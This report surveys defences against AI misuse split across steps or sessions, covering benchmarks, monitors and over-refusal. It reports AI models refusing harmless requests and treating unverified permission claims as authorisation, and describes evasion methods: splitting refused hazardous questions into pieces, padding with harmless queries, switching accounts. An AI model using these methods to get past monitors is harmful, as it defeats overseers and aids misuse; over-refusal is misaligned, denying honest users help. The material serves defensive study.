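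They helped less with the sequences closest to the supplier fraud, in which the agent carries out a series of harmless-looking steps on ordinary data and no step openly puts the pieces together. With ToolShield, the six models refused an average of 36% of these tasks, the lowest rate among the eight types. The highest was 57%, for tasks that hide something harmful in the system's state and trigger it later.

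### Does preparation make agents refuse honest work?

ToolShield can lead an agent to refuse at a preparatory step, before anything harmful has happened. A flag at that point would count as early on the Oxford benchmark. It is important to know whether honest users get the same refusals.

In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude refused none of 170 harmless tasks when its instructions included the lessons, and its success rate fell only slightly, from 95.3% to 94.1%. This suggests that the true refusal rate for tasks of this kind is below about 2%. But these were general tasks, and a harmless task that resembles an attack is more likely to be refused.

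The researchers looked for such cases by asking a model to identify lessons that might be too broad and write harmless tasks those lessons could block. One lesson, for instance, was not to replace all data of a certain type with a single value, but doing so is also a legitimate way to anonymize records. Claude completed all ten tasks, but with so few, the true refusal rate could still be as high as a quarter.

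### Watching the agent's internal state

An outside test found about the same average benefit from ToolShield. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it on MT-AgentRisk with six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*. The average attack success rate fell from 84% to 55% with ToolShield and to 25% with their own method, DART.

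DART reads the model's activations each time new context arrives, such as a user's message or a tool result. It measures how far they have moved since the start of the run in a direction associated with harmful behaviour, so many small movements can together trigger an alarm. Unlike the running scores for chats that rate each turn separately, DART uses activations that depend on everything the agent has read so far.

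Ordinary tool use also moves the activations, and over a long run this drift can hide an attack. DART therefore removes the average movement in harmless runs and its main patterns of variation. Removing these helped most on a second benchmark, where harmful instructions appear in only part of an otherwise harmless run. The share of attacks caught there rose from 7–40% to 60–85%, depending on the model.

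When the total passes a threshold, DART lets the agent continue but adds a reminder that the requests seem to be building towards something unsafe, names the step that contributed most, and has the agent reconsider before its next action. On MT-AgentRisk, DART flagged every attack, yet a quarter still succeeded because the agent carried on despite the reminder or the reminder came too late. Stopping the agent would probably have prevented more harm, but DART also flagged 12% of harmless runs, and a reminder gives those tasks a chance to continue. Even so, the share of harmless requests that the agents did not refuse fell by 8%.

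DART also needs examples of the misbehaviour it is supposed to detect and access to the model's activations. A company that uses a closed model through an interface can't install DART, but it could use ToolShield with any agent that accepts written instructions.

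## What can be done when the pieces arrive in separate conversations or accounts?

DART follows an agent from the start of its run, so an attacker can reset it by starting a new run. Suppose the employee in the supplier fraud asks for the invoices in one chat, changes the bank details in a second, requests the payment form in a third and sends the confirmation in a fourth. Better training can't help the model connect the four, because in each chat it sees only one request, which an honest clerk might also send.

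A record of the user's earlier sessions can supply the evidence that one long conversation would have contained. It can also reveal patterns that no single conversation shows, such as the same odd request every night for a week. But the detector then has to find the relevant steps among everything else the user does with the model.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, give an example from an OpenAI threat report. A group of people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each stage of recruitment, for instance to write cover letters and answer interview questions. Honest applicants might ask for the same help, so the provider had to look across many sequences of requests to find the scheme.

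### Questions that are hard, refused and answerable

Brown and colleagues, most of them at the University of Pennsylvania, created Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD) to measure both how much splitting helps an attacker and how well a provider can detect it. They produced the questions in four stages:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrote multiple-choice questions from WMDP, an existing test of hazardous knowledge, to make them more harmful. This gave 4,800 candidates.
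2. Three strong models that were willing to answer had to agree on the answer, which left 4,042.
3. Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet had to refuse the question, which left 1,227.
4. Weak models had to get the answer wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions. Some cybersecurity questions also passed.

The fourth stage matches DecompBench's requirement that tasks be too hard for a weak model. The third is needed because an attacker would have no reason to split a question that the strong model answers directly. A question that no model can answer would only measure the models' lack of knowledge. The second stage is the weakest because agreement among three models is only a substitute for a correct answer, and they could all make the same mistake.

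Brown and colleagues measure the benefit to the attacker as misuse uplift:

uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of the weak model alone

In January 2025, a man blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He had asked ChatGPT separate questions about explosives, ammunition and the legality of fireworks in Arizona, but had not directly asked how to build a bomb. If a search engine would have given him the same answers, ChatGPT gave him little extra help, even though the attack killed one person and injured seven.

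### How much splitting helped

In the tests, a small open model without strong safeguards split each question into pieces, sent them to a stronger model and worked out the final answer from the replies. It called the stronger model at most twelve times per question. The table shows the share of the 50 biology questions answered correctly, counting refusals as wrong answers.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split, earlier method | Split, improved method |
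|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. But they show that a weak model can combine a stronger model's permitted answers into one the stronger model would have refused to give.

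GPT-5's rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the uplift, because an attacker who gets only refusals can still guess. If the weak model alone gets 25%, as expected from guessing among four options, the uplift is 25.6 percentage points. That is still a large gain on questions chosen to be too hard for the weak model.

On four of the seven models, the best jailbreak did at least slightly better than splitting, though with only 50 questions, a difference of a few points means little. Splitting had its clearest advantage on GPT-5, which resisted the jailbreaks far better than the other models did but was not nearly as good at resisting split questions. This suggests that progress against jailbreaks doesn't automatically carry over to splitting, although one model is weak evidence.

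GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the pieces, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. Many of the pieces were therefore less innocent than the steps in the supplier fraud, and judging them one at a time still hindered the attacker.

The experiments also help show whether splitting works by hiding the purpose or by making the work easier, which DecompBench leaves open. Splitting lowered accuracy on the original WMDP questions, which the strong model was willing to answer, so the gain on the refused questions must come mainly from avoiding refusals. This might not hold for agents, since a long task in a company's software is harder to complete in one go than a multiple-choice question.

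### Judging the user instead of the question

For the detection tests, Brown and colleagues used pieces of the refused questions as harmful examples and pieces of ordinary WMDP questions as harmless ones. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the WMDP questions. Because both groups come from closely related questions, this test is harder and more useful than comparing attacks with chats about an unrelated topic such as cooking.

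Llama Guard 3 had difficulty classifying the pieces one at a time, with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Training it on a fifth of the data raised the AUC to 0.76 on the pieces and 0.89 on the jailbreak prompts. The 0.76 is optimistic because a provider would rarely have examples from the attack it is trying to detect.

The researchers then considered defences that track each user. The simplest gives a classifier the user's most recent queries, fewer than 100 because its context is limited. This worked well when about half of an attacker's queries were harmful. But an attacker can send many unrelated harmless queries to push the earlier steps out of the classifier's context, much as pruning removes them from a long conversation.

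The better defence keeps a buffer of up to 30 queries per user. The trained Llama Guard scores each new query, and the buffer retains the highest-scoring ones, however old they are. A language model then reads the whole buffer and labels the user harmful or harmless. If the label is harmful, the system refuses all of that user's later requests.

A simplified calculation shows how much the buffer helps. Suppose an attacker has sent 400 queries, 40 of them harmful. The 30 most recent would contain three harmful ones on average. If the scores of harmful and harmless queries follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.76 means that the 30 highest-scoring queries would contain about eleven, which gives the model that reads the buffer much more evidence.

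Llama 3 70B's AUC rose from 0.71 for single queries to 0.86 for users, while the trained Llama Guard's rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The larger model was worse at classifying one query but much better at detecting a pattern across thirty, so a provider probably gains little from keeping a record of queries unless a capable model analyzes it.

A detector with an AUC of 0.86 is still far from usable. Brown and colleagues report AUCs and precision-recall curves but no detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. If attackers' and other users' scores followed bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch about 45% of attackers at a 5% false-positive rate and about 21% at 1%. The true figures could be higher or lower.

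Mixing in harmless queries, which is easy for an attacker, also remained effective. The buffer worked better against this than the simple window did, but the false-positive rate still rose considerably for every classifier tested.

### What a buffer of suspicious queries leaves out

The buffer selects queries by how suspicious each one looks alone, so it is least useful against tasks split into steps that each look harmless. Suppose the four steps of the supplier fraud score no higher than the employee's other requests. A buffer holding 30 of 400 queries would then contain all four steps in about one case in 38,000. A buffer that grouped requests by supplier would do much better here, but its designer would have to know in advance to group them that way.

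The method may also be unfair to heavy users. The 30 most suspicious of 400 harmless queries will look worse than the 30 most suspicious of 50, because there are more to choose from. A biologist who uses a model every day could therefore seem more dangerous each month without any change in behaviour. The reader could allow for this if it were given the total number of queries the buffer was drawn from. The experiment included harmless users with 10 to 400 queries each, but these users were simulated from test questions, so the results can't show how the detector would treat a real biologist.

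A flag may also come too late. Brown and colleagues say that a defence succeeds only if it flags an attacker before they complete a harmful task. But their test is to identify which kind of user sent a set of past queries, which doesn't measure whether the flag would have come in time. An attacker needed at most twelve calls per question, so they could complete at least one before building up a long record. Account-level memory is therefore probably better at stopping repeated misuse than at stopping the first task.

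### Keeping an assessment of every conversation

A provider can also store a short judgement of each conversation instead of the user's words. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older page, describes tracking which users and customers break the company's rules and starting automatic actions or reviews when set thresholds are reached. This tracking is unreliable if individual conversations are misjudged.

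Anthropic has since found a cheap way to get better judgements. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system that gives Claude a short extra instruction after each of its replies, telling it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude's assessment states:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, and what kind of harm;
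- how high a priority it should have for human review;
- whether Claude refused;
- what led to the assessment, in one sentence.

A separate classifier would have to reread everything. Claude has just processed the conversation, so it only needs to read the instruction and write a few tokens.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June 2026 self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, which is good evidence that it is useful in practice.

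However, the 78% measures agreement with a stronger classifier that also judges one conversation at a time. If the employee spreads the supplier fraud over four chats, both classifiers would probably rate each chat harmless. The missed fraud wouldn't lower the 78%, because the two would still agree.

A Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that across four sizes of model, the share of violations caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. It does not explain how the 96% relates to the 78% for Fable 5, and the two tests may have used different conversations. The account's figures are second-hand, but Zhang and colleagues also say that the assessments improve as the models do.

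凤凰网 also reports that self-assessment works poorly as a live block. It lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which message triggered the block and try another. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background, where users don't see the result. If this is right, the trade-off is that attackers can't learn from a hidden flag, but the current conversation continues.

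### What grouping the flags adds

According to 凤凰网, Anthropic groups the flags by organization every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety team. In one case, the flags reportedly led to the discovery of more than 100,000 serious violations by a single customer.

Grouping helps when each conversation gives a weak but real signal. Suppose every user has 20 conversations a day and the flags are independent:

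| Chance that a conversation gets a flag | At least one flag in a day | At least three flags in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (a harmless user) | 18% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 64% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 99% | 79% |

Acting on a single flag would affect 18% of harmless users every day. Waiting for three flags would reduce this to 0.1% and would still catch 79% of attackers who set off a flag in a fifth of their conversations. False flags also cluster on particular users, so a security researcher could regularly reach three.

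Like the running scores for single conversations, grouping can't find an attacker whose conversations look no more suspicious than anyone else's. To catch this attacker, a provider would have to compare the content of unflagged conversations.

A provider that groups conversations by organization needs to compare the number of flags with the amount of traffic, because a company with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 100 false flags. The provider could also look for a sudden rise in one kind of harm. But four conversations by one employee would barely change the figures for a large company, so grouping by organization is better suited to finding a large operation than a single fraud.

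### Can a model judge its own conversation?

In a short commentary, *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, the developer O'Shei (2026) objects that the model assessing the conversation is the same model that just answered. If a manipulative prompt persuaded Claude to help, the same prompt may persuade it that the help was harmless. A small separate classifier understands less but is at least isolated from whatever persuaded the main model.

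This concern is reasonable for jailbreaks, though a separate classifier that reads the transcript also reads the manipulative text. It matters less for tasks split across sessions, where the attacker usually doesn't need to persuade the model of anything. An independent judge that saw only the chat about bank details would be just as likely to approve it. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed limits that a model's own reasoning can't override, such as a rule about which systems an agent may reach. Such limits could also help against split tasks, because they don't depend on anyone recognizing the task's purpose.

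### When the provider keeps no data

Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's replies. This protects confidential work but also removes the record that account-level detection needs. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the older safeguards for these customers screened each request individually.

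Attackers may have reason to target these customers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), some misuse involves login details stolen or misappropriated from business customers, and this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A thief with such an account would also have benefited from its privacy protections.

Anthropic is trying to solve this problem with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It announced the system in September 2026, after working on it with more than 100 customers, and opened a public beta in November. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud storage and encrypts them with its own keys. Automated safety systems scan them there for patterns across requests. When they find one, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can retrieve and investigate.

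Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after transferring the data to the customer's storage. Their staff can't read the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't use them for training. The alerts contain no prompts or replies, so a customer can pass them to its other security software without sharing the conversations.

The arrangement suits the supplier fraud well. The employee works for the customer, so the alert would go to people who can read the stored conversations, check who the employee is and phone the supplier, none of which Anthropic could do from the text alone.

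An alert to a customer's own security team may achieve nothing if the customer itself is running the fraud. The same problem arises if the person who investigates the alerts is also committing the fraud.

The system can also detect agents that go beyond what their users wanted, for example by exploiting a software flaw to enter an internal database. This may be an important use, because in these cases the customer has a strong reason to act on the alert. Pogorelec gives no detection or false-positive rates, so it isn't yet clear how well the system works.

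### How much does a safeguard need to remember?

The designs make different compromises between privacy and detection:

| What someone keeps | Who holds it | Could it connect four harmless-looking chats? |
|---|---|---|
| A user's most recent queries | Provider | Only if all four are recent |
| A user's most suspicious queries | Provider | Only if all four score unusually high |
| Flags on single conversations | Provider | No, if none of the four gets a flag |
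| Full conversations, read by automated systems | Customer | Yes in principle, but its accuracy is unknown |

Storing less data is better for privacy, but the provider must then decide in advance which details to keep. When a task has been split up well, it is hard to know which details matter until the last step arrives. A provider could compromise by storing a neutral one-line description of every conversation, such as "changed a supplier's bank details", and searching the descriptions for risky combinations. These would reveal less than transcripts, although a year of them could still reveal a great deal about a person.

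It also matters who reads the record. Many people would mind an automated system reading it less than an employee of the provider doing so. But Enterprise Frontier Safeguards leaves the conversations with the customer, which is the employer when the user is an employee. This better protects the company's secrets from Anthropic, but the employee may have less privacy at work than before. Individual users of a chat service have no security team or storage of their own, so there is no obvious equivalent for them.

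### Changing accounts

All account-level methods assume that the provider can tell which requests come from the same person. Brown and colleagues state this assumption and note that attackers may try to get around it by changing accounts. If the employee uses four accounts, each contains only one step. In the two-supplier example, using separate accounts would mean that even the best detector could again do no better than guess.

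An attacker who changes accounts may need a new payment method or phone number each time, and a mistake can link the accounts. Identity checks would make switching harder, but they would also require honest users to hand over documents, and they would do little against someone who has stolen a real customer's login.

Providers can look for other links, such as shared payment details, network addresses or unusual phrases. These can help against careless attackers, but they can also connect innocent people. Everyone in an office may share a network address, and two clerks there may deal with the same supplier. If one changed the supplier's bank details and the other then made a payment, a detector that treated them as one person might raise a false alarm.

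How the provider responds to a flag affects how quickly attackers switch accounts. If the provider refuses all further requests, as the buffer defence does, the attacker learns that they can no longer use the account. A quiet review gives the provider time to find related accounts, but the attacker can keep using the flagged one in the meantime.

### Dividing the work among several models

An attacker can also send different steps to different companies, which leaves each provider with an incomplete record even if its own monitoring is perfect. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, the small model that combined the answers could run on the attacker's own computer. The provider of the strong model would then see neither the original question nor the final result, and no company's logs would contain the whole task.

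The same can happen within one company's products. Anthropic's models are available through Amazon's and Google's cloud services as well as its own platform. In some cloud versions of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the cloud company runs the monitoring and all the data stays in its environment. This helps confidentiality, but an attacker who uses stolen logins from two customers would probably leave half of the record with each.

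Companies could in principle combine their records. Anthropic shares intelligence from its investigations with authorities and industry partners where it considers this appropriate, which can help another provider recognize a known group or its methods. But this usually happens after an investigation, so it is unlikely to connect two ordinary requests made at different companies on the same afternoon. To do that, companies would have to compare their users' activity continuously, which would be far more intrusive than anything described here and still wouldn't cover models that people run themselves.

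Some tasks are better checked outside the AI providers' records. The supplier fraud has to go through the company's accounting system, whichever models and AI accounts the employee uses. That system can record when someone changes a supplier's bank details and hold the next payment until a second person confirms them. This check requires no information about anyone's purpose or conversations, and it delays honest clerks only briefly. No such shared checkpoint exists when the attacker only wants information, because the attacker combines the pieces on their own computer.

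## What does wider context cost people with legitimate requests?

A safeguard that infers purpose from a user's record treats people differently, and some honest users fare worse than they would if it assessed each message alone. By contrast, a rule that holds any payment after a change of bank details delays every clerk equally, without treating any of them as a suspect.

Suppose a nurse preparing a training course asks a model how people die of overdoses, then asks for the usual dose of a common painkiller. Thousands of people ask the second question every day, but after the first it could look like a sign of danger, and the model may refuse or reply with a crisis line number. Context can also help the nurse, since the model might have answered both questions in full if the first message had mentioned the course.

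A wrong refusal can also make the next one more likely, because it becomes part of the record. For instance, some agent monitors in the Oxford benchmark rated the agent's own refusals as highly suspicious.

### What single-prompt tests can show

The two best-known tests of over-refusal use isolated prompts. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, and 200 harmful prompts for comparison. One version of OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a hand-filtered set of 962 OR-Bench prompts from ten sensitive categories and counts both direct and indirect refusals.

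The best current models rarely fail tests of this kind. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model refused none of them without a system prompt, and 0.34% on Claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. The share of harmful requests it helped with was 5.3% without a system prompt and 0.5% on Claude.ai. That reduction is worth about one wrong refusal in every 300 harmless requests.

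However, these figures leave out the classifiers that run alongside the model, and they don't measure the nurse's problem because each request was tested on its own. Anthropic's multi-turn tests mostly simulate users who are working towards something harmful. Its automated audit does score over-refusal in longer sessions, and Mythos 5.1 was about as uncooperative in these as other recent Claude models, but the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

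### What happens when a user explains

*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CarryOnBench, the closest thing to a test of the nurse's problem. It tests whether models become more helpful when a harmless user explains their purpose. It starts from 398 questions that sound harmful but have an innocent purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and later explains that the question is for a marketing course.

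A program chose each follow-up from a fixed set of moves, and Gemini 3 Flash worded it. Some moves explain the purpose or approach the subject from a more clearly innocent angle. Others only complain about the refusal, reword the question or acknowledge the reply. For each question, the researchers listed about 18 pieces of harmless information the user would need, and measured helpfulness by counting how many the model supplied. GPT-5.2 rated the harmfulness of every reply from 1 to 5.

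The table shows six of the 14 models. The first four columns give the share of the listed information that the model supplied, and the last two give the average harmfulness of the worst reply in each conversation.

| Model | First reply | Purpose stated at the start | Several turns, no explanation | Several turns, with explanation | Harm, no explanation | Harm, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
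| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 15.3% | 52.5% | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 28.5% | 49.9% | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 31.4% | 57.4% | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 42.8% | 65.4% | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.6% | 72.1% | 48.6% | 74.8% | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Most models supplied roughly twice as much information when users stated their purpose at the start, so the models had the information but withheld it when users gave no purpose. In longer conversations, users who explained themselves got 17 to 37 percentage points more of what they needed than users who only persisted.

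Zheng and colleagues also found that 13 of the 14 models supplied more information when the explanation was spread over several turns than when it was given all at once. Their conclusion that explaining over several turns works better is doubtful, because the conversations contain four replies on average and a piece of information counts if it appears in any of them, whereas a single prompt gets one reply.

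Harmfulness was 0.4 to 1.3 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 5, in conversations with an explanation than in those without one. The paper describes this loss of safety as minimal, but an increase of 1.3 points is substantial.

The benchmark also includes only honest users, so a model that accepted every user's explanation would score very well. An attacker could send the same sentence about a marketing course, and the benchmark doesn't test how a model would respond to that.

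Tests of longer conversations are harder to find. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) includes one with 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each. The model gets the scenario with the first prompt. After that, it gets only the latest prompt and up to four of its own recent replies, so by the end its only information about the innocent setting is whatever those replies repeat. Over 20 turns, three models refused about as often as in the benchmark's other tests with context, or slightly less often. Refusals can also accumulate when the next scripted prompt doesn't fit the model's earlier replies.

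The 600 conversations in *TRACE*'s training data that lead up to OR-Bench prompts could serve as the basis for a better test.

### The same task with three different purposes

A good safeguard should help the marketing student and stop the impostor. *OpenSafeIntent*, released in July 2026 by a group led from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tests this by keeping the task the same and changing only the user's apparent intent. It has 805 prompts in 115 sets. Each set contains a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version of one request, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four students reviewed the result.

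The benchmark multiplies helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, by safety, which is either 0 or 1, so an unsafe answer scores 0. Across all three versions, GPT-5.4 had the highest average of the 20 models, 0.56, and the overall average was 0.42. A perfect score isn't realistic, because a model can't do much to help with a malicious request.

The researchers also count how often a model is safe on all three versions of a task. A model that is safe on 80% of the prompts of each kind could be safe on all three versions of anywhere from 40% to 80% of tasks, depending on how often its failures fall on the same tasks. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was more often safe on all three versions.

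The results are fairly reassuring for honest users. Models almost never refused the dual-use version outright. When a model answered both the harmless and the dual-use versions safely, its dual-use answer was only 0.04 less helpful. Most of the lost points came from answers that revealed too much information.

Wording affected models' answers more than it should. In 25% of the sets of dual-use rewordings, a model answered some versions safely and others unsafely. Even among safe answers to the same question, the gap in helpfulness between the best and worst averaged 0.04 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two people with the same innocent need could therefore get noticeably different help from Claude because they worded their requests differently.

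The most surprising result is about general answers, which many developers treat as a safe compromise. Suppose someone asks how a change to a supplier's bank details could go unnoticed. A model could answer directly, describe in general terms where checks on such changes tend to fail, or answer a safer question by explaining concretely how to design a good check.

| Response to a dual-use request | Share of responses | Judged unsafe |
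|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 22% | 52% |
| General answer to the original question | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer question | 54% | 19% |

General answers were unsafe at least as often as direct ones, perhaps because an overview can still reveal the weak spot. The comparison isn't controlled, since models may choose general answers for the riskiest requests. The automatic grader is also least reliable on dual-use prompts, where its harm ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale, while one person typically differed from the others by 0.56. Even so, the gap between the last two rows is large enough to suggest that vagueness alone gives little protection.

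### Judging the answer instead of the person

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which rewards answers that are both helpful and safe, tries to avoid guessing about intent. In the first stage, Yuan and colleagues train the model to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. When a request concerns harmful wrongdoing, the model should consider whether its answer would meaningfully help someone carry it out. For example, it should answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known techniques.

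Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, using prompts drawn from a sample of about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts. The version trained on safe completion was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. They also report that it was substantially more helpful.

This approach is safer than inferring intent when users lie, because the answer is safe to give to anyone. The model doesn't have to decide whether the user is really a marketing student, or imply that they are a criminal.

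Honest experts get the limited answer too. A licensed pyrotechnician who asks for the details of a firing circuit is told to consult the manufacturer, however good the reason for asking. A judge that could establish the user's purpose and authority could help more.

The method still takes some account of intent. If a user openly states a wish to do harm, the model should refuse even information it would otherwise give. This one-sided rule makes sense because people rarely invent a harmful purpose but can easily invent an innocent one.

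GPT-5.4 had this kind of training, and its high score is some evidence for the approach. But the model did not always keep to limits it could identify. When *OpenSafeIntent* showed it dual-use prompts that it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response was appropriate, it often chose a limited answer or a refusal.

Safe completion is probably the better default for questions about dangerous subjects. It helps less with actions such as filling in a payment form, which have no limited version. The graders could consider the earlier conversation, but they would still need some evidence of purpose or permission.

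### What defences cost in refusals and accuracy

Other safeguards also have drawbacks. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied 11 defences to six small open models. One is intention analysis, in which the model first states the user's purpose. In Self-Defend, the model first checks the request for harm. A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability, SmoothLLM runs the model on several altered copies of each prompt, and Self-Paraphrase has the model rewrite the request before answering.

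The table averages the results for five of the six models. It counts only full refusals, because the paper's figures for partial refusals don't seem to use a single definition.

| Defence | Harmful requests accepted | Harmless but alarming prompts refused | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Intention analysis | 9.4% | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 47.6% | 26.0% |
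| Perplexity filter | 17.5% | 15.8% | 43.8% |
| SmoothLLM | 16.9% | 8.5% | 3.4% |
| Self-Paraphrase | 26.6% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

Intention analysis halved the share of harmful requests that the models accepted, but more than tripled refusals of ordinary requests. Self-Defend blocked nearly all harmful requests, but also a quarter of ordinary ones. Llama Guard, which checks the output, refused only 2.7% of ordinary requests but hardly improved safety, with 17.2% of harmful requests still accepted.

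The harmful requests here are the plain ones from XSTest, not jailbreaks, so the first column may understate the benefit of defences designed for disguised or garbled prompts.

Some defences also made the models worse at unrelated work. With intention analysis, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 81% to 62% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 80% to 30% for Qwen2-7B and from 55% to 1% for Mistral 7B. Drops this large suggest that these small models lost track of the task, and accuracy would probably fall much less in a current frontier model. SmoothLLM's main drawback is that it increased time and energy use by more than 400% each on Llama.

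The perplexity filter blocked 44% of ordinary requests and almost none of the harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues still recommend rule-based filters, including this one, as the safest default for general assistants, because they preserve accuracy and cost little to run. The blocking results make that recommendation hard to accept for the perplexity filter.

### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

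Even a far more accurate detector makes mostly false accusations if few users mean harm. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 94% of these and flags 1% of the harmless ones. Anthropic reports about the same figures for Claude's self-assessment on high-priority conversations. In a million conversations:

- 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 94 of them;
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

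Of the 10,093 flags, 94 are correct, or about 1 in 107. A flag is informative, since it raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to 0.93%, but it would be a poor reason to close someone's account.

For half its flags to be right at the same recall, the detector could flag only about 1 harmless conversation in 10,600. Checking the flagged conversations with a second detector of the same quality could achieve nearly as much. The second detector would also flag 88 of the harmful ones and 100 of the harmless ones, so 47% of its flags would be right. This assumes that the two make unrelated mistakes, but detectors that read the same conversation will often be misled by the same innocent details. A second check helps more if it uses different evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier.

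The burden also falls unevenly. At a 1% false-positive rate, if all the false flags landed on the 2% of harmless conversations that concern sensitive subjects, half of those conversations would be flagged. A toxicologist could therefore find that rate intolerable even if most people barely noticed it.

How much a false flag harms an honest user depends on what happens after it. On most interfaces, when Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 responds instead, so the user still gets an answer, though a weaker one. One downside is that the older model sometimes answers requests that the newer one would have refused.

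Some false positives are deliberate. When Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5, it explained that its cybersecurity classifiers have a "safety margin", a band of harmless and low-risk requests that they block to miss fewer dangerous ones. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and harmless. Its classifiers are meant to block the first two, and also block a large fraction of the third. The second group includes penetration testing, in which companies pay specialists to attack their own systems. Anthropic acknowledges that this is everyday professional work, distinguished from crime by "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It still blocks these requests until it can better restrict access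 to people it knows to be legitimate.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic allowed searches for vulnerabilities in source code and reduced false positives on defensive work. The classifiers still block more defensive coding than those for Opus 5, which Anthropic accepts because the newer model could do more damage if misused. That is reasonable, but Anthropic measured the nearly perfect over-refusal scores without these classifiers, so the scores don't reflect what security professionals experience.

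### Anyone can invent a purpose

If an explanation gets an honest user a better answer, attackers will offer explanations too. Claiming to own the target system was among the most common methods in the Talos logs.

A claim is evidence of innocence only if honest users make it more often than attackers do. Suppose 30% of honest security testers mention their authorization and the rest see no need to, while 90% of attackers claim to have it. The claim then triples the odds that the user is an attacker. If a safeguard is more lenient toward users who make such claims, attackers will learn to make them too, so the evidence gets worse as the rule becomes known.

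Anthropic measures this weakness in an automated audit. Another Claude model tests each model in about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a judge model scores the results. One score covers cases in which the tested model treats a claim of permission as verified and then does something it would otherwise decline. Mythos 5.1 did this somewhat more than Opus 5 and about as much as Mythos 5. The scores don't measure how often this happens in real use.

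Human reviewers noticed related problems in long conversations. Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also slightly more likely than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user presented this as an academic or historical exercise.

Resisting invented claims of authority doesn't seem to require many extra refusals, at least on single prompts. Without a system prompt, Opus 5 refused only 0.09% of harmless requests and was still harder to persuade with false claims than Mythos 5.1, which also has a low over-refusal rate.

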